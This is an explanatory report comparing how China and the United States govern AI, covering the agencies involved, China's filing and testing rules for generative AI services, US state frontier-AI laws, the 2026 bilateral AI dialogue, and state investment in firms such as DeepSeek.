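# Chinese and US AI governance compared: state direction, company independence and the talks on AI guardrails

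## The two systems and the talks between them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and in 2026 their governments began formal talks about its risks. The talks grew out of three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. After the first, in Beijing in May, the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). At the second, in Washington in September, they established the dialogue and agreed to set up a direct line for discussing AI incidents (the incident channel). The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China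 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wordings, which nearly match apart from the name. After the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's account is the only source for that agreement, since no written statement released after the talks contains it, as the US broadcaster VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

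The talks are about what negotiators call "guardrails", meaning limits, tests and warning procedures intended to reduce the risk from AI. Bessent described the aims fairly concretely in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The systems matter because a different mixture of officials and companies in each country has to carry out a promise to test a model or report an accident.

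Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is usually ordinary a year later, so any agreement about frontier models needs a rule for deciding which ones count. Officials and researchers worry about cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. How a model is released also matters, because a company that keeps its model on computers it controls can withdraw the model or cut off a user, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

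### Who governs AI in China

China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the ministries, courts and regulators. Formally, it has two hierarchies. In the state hierarchy, the State Council, China's cabinet, sits above the ministries. In the Party hierarchy, the Politburo and its Standing Committee sit above commissions for particular fields. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, mapped both after the May summit. He writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside the state bodies. The ministries and regulators still write nearly all the AI rules, while the commissions above them give direction and approval and rarely deal with the detail.

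The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) links the Party and state hierarchies. It is both the main regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI and the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi chairs. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies behind the talks. In keeping with these Party ties, the CAC's first concern with chatbots was content security, which means keeping politically forbidden material out of AI output. It runs the filing system, under which public generative AI services are assessed and registered before launch. Its interests have widened in the past two years or so. In September 2025 two bodies under its guidance, the standards committee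 TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, published a second version of a framework of AI risks that covers loss of control and misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields.

China's leaders apparently gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries after the release of ChatGPT alarmed them about the gap with the United States. Nobody announced this, but Sheehan infers it partly from the NDRC's place as second signatory on important regulations since mid-2023. He says it is unclear from outside how the coordination works or how effective it is. The NDRC also publicly leads the "AI+" plan, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

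Several ministries also have a role alongside these two. The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the 2017 national AI plan, and since 2023 it has housed the office of another Party commission, for science and technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and technical standards, and co-signs the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad through its arms control department, but it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the others. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. The army follows AI through its own channel.

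The AI Dialogue is separate from all of these. China's commerce ministry said in September that it falls under the existing trade consultations, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in charge, as Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Months earlier, Sheehan had named He as the logical counterpart because He already negotiated with Bessent on trade and had once run the NDRC.

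### Who governs AI in the United States

No US agency has the CAC's power to stop a general-purpose model before launch. The closest thing to a government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department, formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI by voluntary agreement and can only make recommendations. Its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluation reports.

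Other parts of the executive branch have authority but less knowledge of frontier models, and Asia Society describes them as competing for the lead. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft a June 2026 executive order on testing models for cyber capabilities. The order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release for classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) has far more institutional weight and also wants a say over releases. The White House science office has mostly promoted AI. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. The Treasury has little history in AI policy but leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to Bessent.

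The US president does not control Congress, the courts or the states. Congress can pass laws that bind the companies, and it controls the agencies' budgets. Courts can block a federal order or hold a company liable for harm, and states can legislate where Congress has not. These bodies need not agree with the negotiators. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development in the same month that Trump was speaking against "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. Chinese provinces have much less room to set their own rules, since any local rule that contradicts national law is invalid.

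Sorted by task, the two sets of bodies line up roughly like this:

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAC with TC260 and CNCERT; research institutes | CAISI; Energy Department |
| Security and intelligence | Public security and state security ministries; the army | NSA and other intelligence agencies; cyber agencies |
| Economic and technology policy | NDRC; industry and science ministries | Commerce Department; White House science office |
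| Talks with the other side | He Lifeng; foreign and commerce ministries | Bessent and the Treasury; State Department |
| Final decisions | Xi, the Standing Committee and the Party commissions | The president, within limits set by Congress and the courts |

The first row compares two different kinds of organization. China's nominal counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not.

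### The companies

Among US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the best-known models; Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out most of the computing power; and Nvidia designs the chips. The large Chinese firms are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei. Younger Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, mainly develop models.

The American AI industry is more concentrated and carries more weight in its economy. In *China's AI Policies*, a working draft whose figures may still change, Jernite, Chen and colleagues estimate that about fifteen firms with large stakes in AI made up about 38% of the value of US listed equity in June 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic included at their private valuations. Their similar estimate for sixteen Chinese firms is about 23%, excluding Huawei, for which they had no usable valuation. They also counted the organisations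 that had published an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. This count cannot be used to rank the two countries by capability, because it excludes American developers that do not release the weights of their models of this size. But it is relevant to guardrails, because rules that depend on a developer's continuing control over its model would be poorly suited to much of the Chinese output.

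### Three differences, and how to recognise them

The two systems differ most in who decides what AI is for, how far people may criticise it in public, and how independent the companies are. Superficial contrasts are easy to find on each point, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a real one.

Both governments publish AI plans, so having a plan does not show who decides what AI is for. Cases where a plan conflicts with a company's commercial interest are informative. If Chinese firms then move money and staff towards the state's priority, while American firms carry on and leave the government to adapt, the state decides the purpose of AI in China and private companies largely decide it in the US. Jernite and colleagues describe something close to this, with American strategy flowing through large companies that depend on the state without taking its direction, and Chinese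 strategy running from a central government hub to private companies.

An absence of public criticism does not show that criticism is forbidden, because contented people are quiet too. Evidence that China and the US differ in the debate they permit has to include penalties, such as officials deleting criticism of AI policy or closing the critic's account, and it has to show that American critics do not face the same. Ideally it would also separate criticism of AI from subjects that Chinese censors already police.

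A company is independent to the extent that it can refuse a government demand, go to court, criticise officials or sell itself to a foreign buyer, and still stay in business. The United States is not the complete opposite of China in this respect, since contract disputes and national-security designations affected Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Because so few firms supply the leading models, pressure on one or two of them has wide effects. The two countries can still differ in how much recourse a company has once the pressure starts.

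### One state position or many agencies

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang answers all three questions by saying that in China, the state decides. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) starts from a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. She argues that the gap can't be taken at face value because censors remove much of the criticism and, since 2012, the government has broken up the independent organisations that could turn private complaints into pressure. Founders keep quiet about what AI is for because they have seen what happened to businessmen who looked too independent. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions and parents who sue chatbot makers try to influence policy from outside the government.

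Wang concedes that some criticism gets through in China, for instance on job losses and scams, and that the government responds to social concerns, though from above and on its own terms. She concludes from this that American negotiators will come to the talks under pressure from an open quarrel at home, while the Chinese side will bring "a more unified state position". She also warns Washington that for the Chinese leadership "AI safety" includes ideological control, and that the government's stated priorities do not cover everything Chinese people worry about.

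Sheehan instead emphasizes that the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. China sent officials from six bodies to an earlier round of AI talks in 2024. In its briefing, Asia Society goes further and calls Chinese AI governance "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another and no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. It also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test a model are not the people with the authority to make decisions. On this view, China's foreign ministry could accept a proposal in good faith but be unable to make the CAC or the security ministries act on it.

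These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang is writing about the state's hold over everyone outside it, the other two about rivalry inside it, and a government can silence its critics while its own agencies fight over who runs AI policy. The disagreement that remains is over Wang's last step, from the absence of outside pressure to unity at the negotiating table. That step needs more support than she gives it, since rival ministries can divide a government as well as voters can. But the case for fragmentation is also thinner than the organisation charts make it look. Overlapping mandates do not prove that the overlap ever changed a Chinese position, and Sheehan himself describes parts of his account as informed speculation. An observed case would be worth more than either argument: Chinese negotiators accept a measure, and the agency that has to apply it either does or does not.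 (Whether a centralised state bargains better even when it is united is a further question.)

### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three differences and on what an agreement could achieve. None of them is good enough alone.

- Plans, laws and regulations are public and fairly easy to compare. They record what a government intends, and enforcement may be looser or harsher than the text.
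- Ownership, funding and contract data show that a government has a lever over a company. They seldom show whether anyone has pulled it.
- Open clashes between companies and governments come closest to a direct test of independence. The trouble is selection: a firm that gives way early leaves no clash to study, and this probably happens more often where the penalties are worse.
- Experiments on censorship can measure what a chatbot refuses to discuss, but not easily whether law, caution or training data caused the refusal. Surveys have a different problem, because people who live with censorship may answer cautiously, or may never have met the case against AI.
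- Companies' safety practices are known mostly from what the companies publish, so a firm that tests and says nothing looks the same as a firm that does not test.
- Bargaining theory gives reasons why a promise between governments might hold, under assumptions that may not fit either of these two. Past agreements are real cases, but there are few of them, and the best-known ones limited weapons that governments owned. Private firms build most frontier models.

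## What plans, laws and regulations say

China and the United States set out what they want AI for mostly in plans, which bind officials at most. Government powers over companies are set out in other documents, such as filing rules, technical standards and, in the United States, state statutes.

### What the Chinese plans want from AI

The State Council issued China's first national AI plan in July 2017, and it now matters mainly as history. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In *Full text*, the official English version of his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) claimed that "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least that much, though it isn't clear that he was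 counting the same industries. The 2017 plan treated AI as something China still had to build, while the later plans are mostly about using it.

The AI+ plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to Jernite and colleagues, its milestones are adoption rates for AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in) of at least 70% by 2027 and at least 90% by 2030. By 2035 AI should "enter a new stage". Adoption is a loose measure, since a phone with a built-in assistant could presumably count, but the targets still show how widely the government wants AI to spread. In May 2026 the CAC added detail in a document on AI agents, recommending their use in research, factories, consumer platforms, schools, hospitals and government offices, and calling for people to keep the final say over what agents decide.

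The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, has more legal force. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it in March 2026. A newly adopted law on development planning requires every ministry and local government to draw up arrangements that follow the plan. Fiscal, monetary and industrial policy must be consistent with it, and central funds go first to the projects it names. The State Council can propose changes, but the legislature must approve them. On AI, the plan and AI+ together call for very large computing clusters, clean power for them, and a national system for scheduling computing capacity.

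None of this obliges a private company to build anything. The plan influences companies through the officials who hand out money, land and permits, and those officials have their own incentives. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the Shanghai conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes four measures on which superiors judge regional leaders: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at Asia Society, thinks every local AI policy can be traced to those four. If he is right, mayors are most enthusiastic about carrying out the parts of the national plan that also bring in employers.

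Xi's speech is the most authoritative recent statement of what the leadership wants. He called AI a new engine of growth and a "trusted tool for humanity", and said it must always remain under human control. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An AI safety researcher at the conference joked to Paul Triolo, another Asia Society contributor, that Xi's safety passages "could have been written by me". Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American chip controls.

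But the speech is much more specific about development than about safety. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He made no comparable promise on safety, such as requiring Chinese developers to run a test or share results.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

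Xi's speech also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members. China had become the first to approve the agreement, when its legislature's Standing Committee voted for it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy is a member.

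SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a Council of members that makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's first priority is building AI skills and access in developing countries, followed by matching countries that need AI projects with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. The briefing describes no power to inspect models or give orders to members' companies. WAICO's agenda is still open. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian delegates asked for an ethics department at a first summit in Beijing.

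Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival to the UN that would spread Chinese standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. In practice, he expects it to complement the UN's plans for a global AI fund, since both would pay for training and access. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, is more worried about the principles. She finds that China's proposals since 2023 have repeatedly called for respect for national sovereignty, cooperation between states and a right to development, but have not mentioned freedom of expression or access to information. Wang sees this as an attempt to make the state's authority over AI look normal everywhere.

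Her reading of the texts is hard to dispute, but WAICO has hardly begun work, so any claim about its effect on people's rights is still a forecast. It has limited importance for the talks with Washington, though it shows that what the Chinese government says about AI safety has a second audience, which cares more about affordable access than about frontier risks.

### The filing system, step by step

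The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the main text on what Chinese officials may order a company to do. The CAC and six other bodies issued them in July 2023, after softening an earlier draft. Providers must "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the country's image. The CAC checks compliance through a filing process before the public gets access to a service.

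1. **Who must file.** Article 17 applies to public generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation". Regulators have read the phrase broadly enough to take in ordinary public chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally, or a laboratory that does not offer it to the public in mainland China, falls outside the Measures.

2. **What the company tests.** It assesses itself, or hires an assessor, against a standard from TC260. The February 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of core socialist values and followed by discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it draws a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions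 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. With another 500 that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%. The training data get a similar check, in which people examine at least 4,000 items and find at least 96% acceptable.

3. **What it hands in.** The company sends the provincial office of the CAC its assessment report, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules its staff used to label data. The provincial office reviews these and may question the model itself.

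4. **Who decides.** The provincial office passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes lists of the services it has accepted. There were 302 by the end of 2024, according to the CAC's own count.

5. **What happens on failure.** Officials send the file back for correction, and until they accept it the company cannot lawfully open the service to the public. Their powers continue after launch. They can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. When a provider finds illegal output, it has to stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter. For breaches that no other law covers, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

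In 2025 China turned TC260's document into a national standard, which took effect that November. The standard is only recommended, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to depart from it. The Measures require an assessment and a filing. They do not call the filing a licence, but it is close to one, because a public service cannot open until its filing is accepted.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is evidently meant to stop companies from passing a censorship test with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything political. Kristy Loke, a researcher who wrote part of the Asia Society collection, sees a similar general pattern since 2023, in which the State Council has told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid discouraging good-faith innovation.

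The first step is weak as a guardrail because companies must file a service only if it reaches the public, regardless of what the underlying model can do. If a Chinese company trained a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks and used it only in-house, the Measures would not require the company to tell anyone. No institute clearly has the power to ask, either. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but he finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect the CAC's decision.

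### From forbidden content to loss of control

Until recently, Chinese tests treated even dangerous chemistry as a kind of forbidden content. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark from CAICT, a state-linked think-tank, that put hazardous chemicals under content security, next to gambling and pornography. A content test shows whether a chatbot will print a forbidden recipe. American evaluators try to find out whether the model makes it easier to produce a weapon than an internet search would, which is a harder question and needs different experts. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its 2024 standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

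The AI Safety Governance Framework deals specifically with these risks. The first edition, published in September 2024, named weapons misuse and the possibility of uncontrollable AI. Version 2.0, published a year later, covers both at much greater length. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and wider effects on society. It lists cyberattacks, help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. It also adds preventing loss of control to the framework's basic principles, and proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary" risks, used ten months later, resembles the framework's wording.

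The framework is not binding, as it contains no penalties and requires no company to file anything. It could become binding the way the content rules did, if TC260 added the new risks to the tests that filing depends on. TC260 would have to add questions and pass marks for cyber or biological capability, and the filing requirement would probably need a new trigger to cover models that are never released to the public.

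People who attended the same conference disagree somewhat about whether this is happening. After the Shanghai conference, Triolo described a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety. Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that in practice safety still meant security and control of information, that misuse of biology or chemistry received little attention, and that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Their accounts differ partly because Triolo wrote about research institutes and evaluators, where interest in frontier risk has clearly grown, while Graylin wrote about regulators and companies. The framework is evidence that the institutes and evaluators influenced an official document, but the filing tests would be better evidence of a change among regulators and companies.

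### Intelligence work, and the AI law that China does not have

Other Chinese laws apply to all companies, including those that make AI. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. The agencies must act lawfully and respect people's rights, but they do not need a judge's approval to request help, and anyone who obstructs them can face detention. Because of the secrecy requirement, outsiders would not normally hear of a request to an AI company or of a refusal.

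American law also compels help with intelligence work. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government can require a communications company to assist with surveillance, ordinarily with an order from a judge on a special court. American companies have gone to court over surveillance demands, while the Chinese statute provides no similar stage at which a company could contest a request before complying. The contrast can be exaggerated, however, because the American court sits in secret and approves most government requests.

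China has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Officials have instead added AI rules to existing law one subject at a time. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that supports research and calls for risk monitoring. The amendments also raised penalties for violations of the law in general.

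Siddiqui and colleagues describe two drafts of a full AI law, both written by scholars. Neither has official status. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft proposes a central AI administration under a Party leading group. The other, by a group of law professors, would work through the existing agencies and require developers of "critical" AI to assess its risks at least once a year. The drafts also consider registration or licences for models above some level of capability or computing power, which the filing system does not include.

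### American purposes and American powers

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, presents AI largely as a source of national advantage. It contains more than 90 recommended federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership abroad. Most direct agencies to remove an obstacle or fund something. Unlike AI+, the plan has no target for how much of the economy should use AI by a given year.

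Even where Chinese and US policies look similar, they differ in how much the state directs companies. On paper, the US federal government sets ambitious goals but leaves companies largely free to choose how to meet them. Both governments have sped up permits for data centres. The Chinese government favours the locations it has chosen, while the American order requires no particular strategy from developers, as Jernite and colleagues point out. To promote AI exports, the US Commerce Department invites groups of companies to design their own packages of chips, models and applications, and then helps with export licences and finance. The companies decide what to sell and where.

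It is less indifferent to content. The Action Plan recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", in the government's judgment. A Chinese reader might reasonably ask how this differs from core socialist values. The main difference is in who has to comply. The American condition applies to companies that want a federal contract, and a developer that loses the contract can still offer its chatbot to everybody else. The Chinese duty applies to every public service. (How far a large customer's wishes change the product that everyone uses is a separate matter, and could narrow the difference.)

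The Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, but does not require developers to take part. The executive order of 2 June 2026 built on this by providing for a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyber operations. Participation is voluntary, early access is limited to 30 days, and the order does not let the government hold back a model that does badly. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell what a good result means. That is awkward for the talks, where Bessent hopes to exchange testing practices with China.

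On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Still, investors, journalists and perhaps a court could cite the public promise against a company that broke it, for example by ignoring its auditor.

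### The binding rules are in the states

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending the requirement.

California has since revived the threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers that train models above the threshold, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes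 broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027.

Neither law makes a company wait for a regulator's approval. The company largely decides what risk is acceptable, writes that down, and answers to the state if it doesn't keep to it. In China, a company must meet thresholds set by the government before it can offer a service to the public, but those thresholds mostly concern forbidden content. American negotiators have no federal counterpart to the CAC, which can keep a service off the market, and Chinese negotiators have no binding rule aimed at catastrophic risk like California's.

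The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court to block the laws or Congress to override them.

### Where the documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, corporate white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and extracted 430 passages. They coded each passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, using a taxonomy adapted from one by Georgetown University.

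Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant there was some agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
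| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing government, industry and experts together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that cannot be explained; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

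Chinese and American documents agree most on the easier subjects, such as making products reliable and consulting experts. On harder subjects, they sometimes use the same term for different things. Both countries' documents favour outside audits, but American ones value the auditor's independence, while an Alibaba white paper suggests a neutral third party for companies that cannot do the testing themselves. Both countries had some form of registration in 2024, but the American one applied to models trained with a great deal of computing power and the Chinese one to services that might influence public opinion. Several American developers listed persuasion by AI as a dangerous capability. The researchers found little about it in the Chinese documents, though Chinese regulators who worry about "social mobilisation" may have something similar in mind.

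The overlap between Chinese and US documents on dangerous capabilities is the finding most relevant to the talks. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for national-security risks and ways to keep advanced models away from criminals and other non-state groups. The second topic has a reasonable basis, since documents from both countries express concern about the theft of model weights.

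The sample has some problems, though. Nine documents from the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, with many coming from the Biden order. Companies supplied nearly half the Chinese passages, 115 of 241. Much of the study therefore compares what one American administration wanted with what Chinese firms said about themselves. The researchers did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether another team would distinguish "moderate" from "weak" in the same way. They acknowledge most of these limitations and warn that the loss of the Biden order affects their results.

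The overlap between the two countries has probably grown in some areas and shrunk in others since then. Framework 2.0 brought the official Chinese list of risks closer to the American one. But the US federal government dropped its reporting requirement, so the overlap on registration now depends on state laws, which the researchers deliberately left out.

### Enforcement and informal orders

Even a clear rule can be a poor guide to what a company experiences. Since 2016 the CAC has run yearly campaigns called Qinglang, meaning a "clear" internet. Their priorities have ranged from pornography to spelling, and lately include unlabelled AI content and networks of AI-run accounts, so a company needs to know this year's priorities as well as the rules. The laws and regulations also don't record how many files the CAC has sent back, or why.

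Informal orders are even harder to detect. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to their best models. At the Shanghai conference that month, leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that no official had pressed them to stop publishing model weights. He suggests that the labs may not yet have heard, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the restriction may be narrower than a ban on open weights. Another possible explanation is that lab leaders had received such a request but had good reason not to tell a visiting American analyst.

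The US government also gives informal instructions. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, without issuing a public order that anyone could read or challenge. More of these instructions come to light in the US than in China because American companies and former officials often talk to reporters. A comparison based on known cases will therefore tend to overstate how much the US government interferes relative to China's, and a comparison based only on statutes will miss informal interference in both countries.

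## Who owns, funds and buys from the AI companies

Governments also influence companies by investing in them and buying from them. A company with a state shareholder or a large police contract may do what officials want without being asked, which leaves even less trace than an informal order. But company registers and procurement records give some idea of how much influence a government could have.

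### How the Chinese state gets into companies

The Chinese state invests in technology largely through guidance funds. A central or local government sets up a fund, puts in public money and raises the rest from state banks, state-owned firms and sometimes private investors. The fund's managers then buy stakes in companies that suit a policy goal. The best known is the national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, whose third phase raised $47 billion in 2024 from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks, according to Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, which cites the Financial Times. An $8.8 billion National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund followed in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). Guidance funds have no special legal power over the firms they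 back and hold only the rights they negotiate as investors.

State investment can also attract private investment. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared government and private venture capital funds in China. The government funds covered more of the country and backed firms with weaker early records. Those firms then grew faster than those backed by private funds, and private funds tended to follow the government funds. So a start-up might want a state investor mainly to attract later investors. The faster growth is harder to interpret, since local governments may also subsidize the firms they back, and weak firms have more room to grow.

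A golden share is usually a much smaller holding with more specific rights. In 2021 an entity owned by several state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought a tiny stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint a director. The other directors can outvote that person, but the state now hears about plans early and can object to them at board meetings.

The Party can have a committee in a company without owning shares in it. Chinese company law requires firms to let Party members organise at work, and the Party's rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three members. In a state-owned firm, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, its formal job is to carry out Party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, and it has no vote on business decisions. A committee's influence depends a lot on who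 runs it. At ByteDance, the committee's secretary has also served as chief editor, which put the Party's representative in charge of content.

Graylin and colleagues report from Shanghai that both central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. A city can offer office space, faster logistics, some computing power and introductions to its leaders, which are often the most valuable part. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can become a liability there. Foreign markets matter to the labs because Chinese consumers pay little for text chatbots and a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. The firms with the best foreign prospects therefore have the strongest reason to refuse state money. Graylin and colleagues do not say how many have done so.

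### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a good test of how much a state shareholding matters, because its two funding rounds in 2026 left a fairly detailed record. Before then, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside money. He changed his mind mainly because rivals were hiring away his researchers, according to *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), from the newsletter CIW. Outside investment would set a price for the shares he could offer staff. In April he raised his direct holding from 1% to 34%, and he already controlled the partnership that held the rest.

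In May the state seemed likely to lead the first round. Tech Times named the national AI fund as lead investor, with the Big Fund also involved, but warned that the terms could change. They had changed by the time the round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion and the AI fund about 980 million, or just under 2% of the total, according to a report on a Hangzhou news site (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

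The AI fund got better terms than anybody else. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other commercial investors had to invest through a limited partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays this account from The Information, a technology news site, and notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

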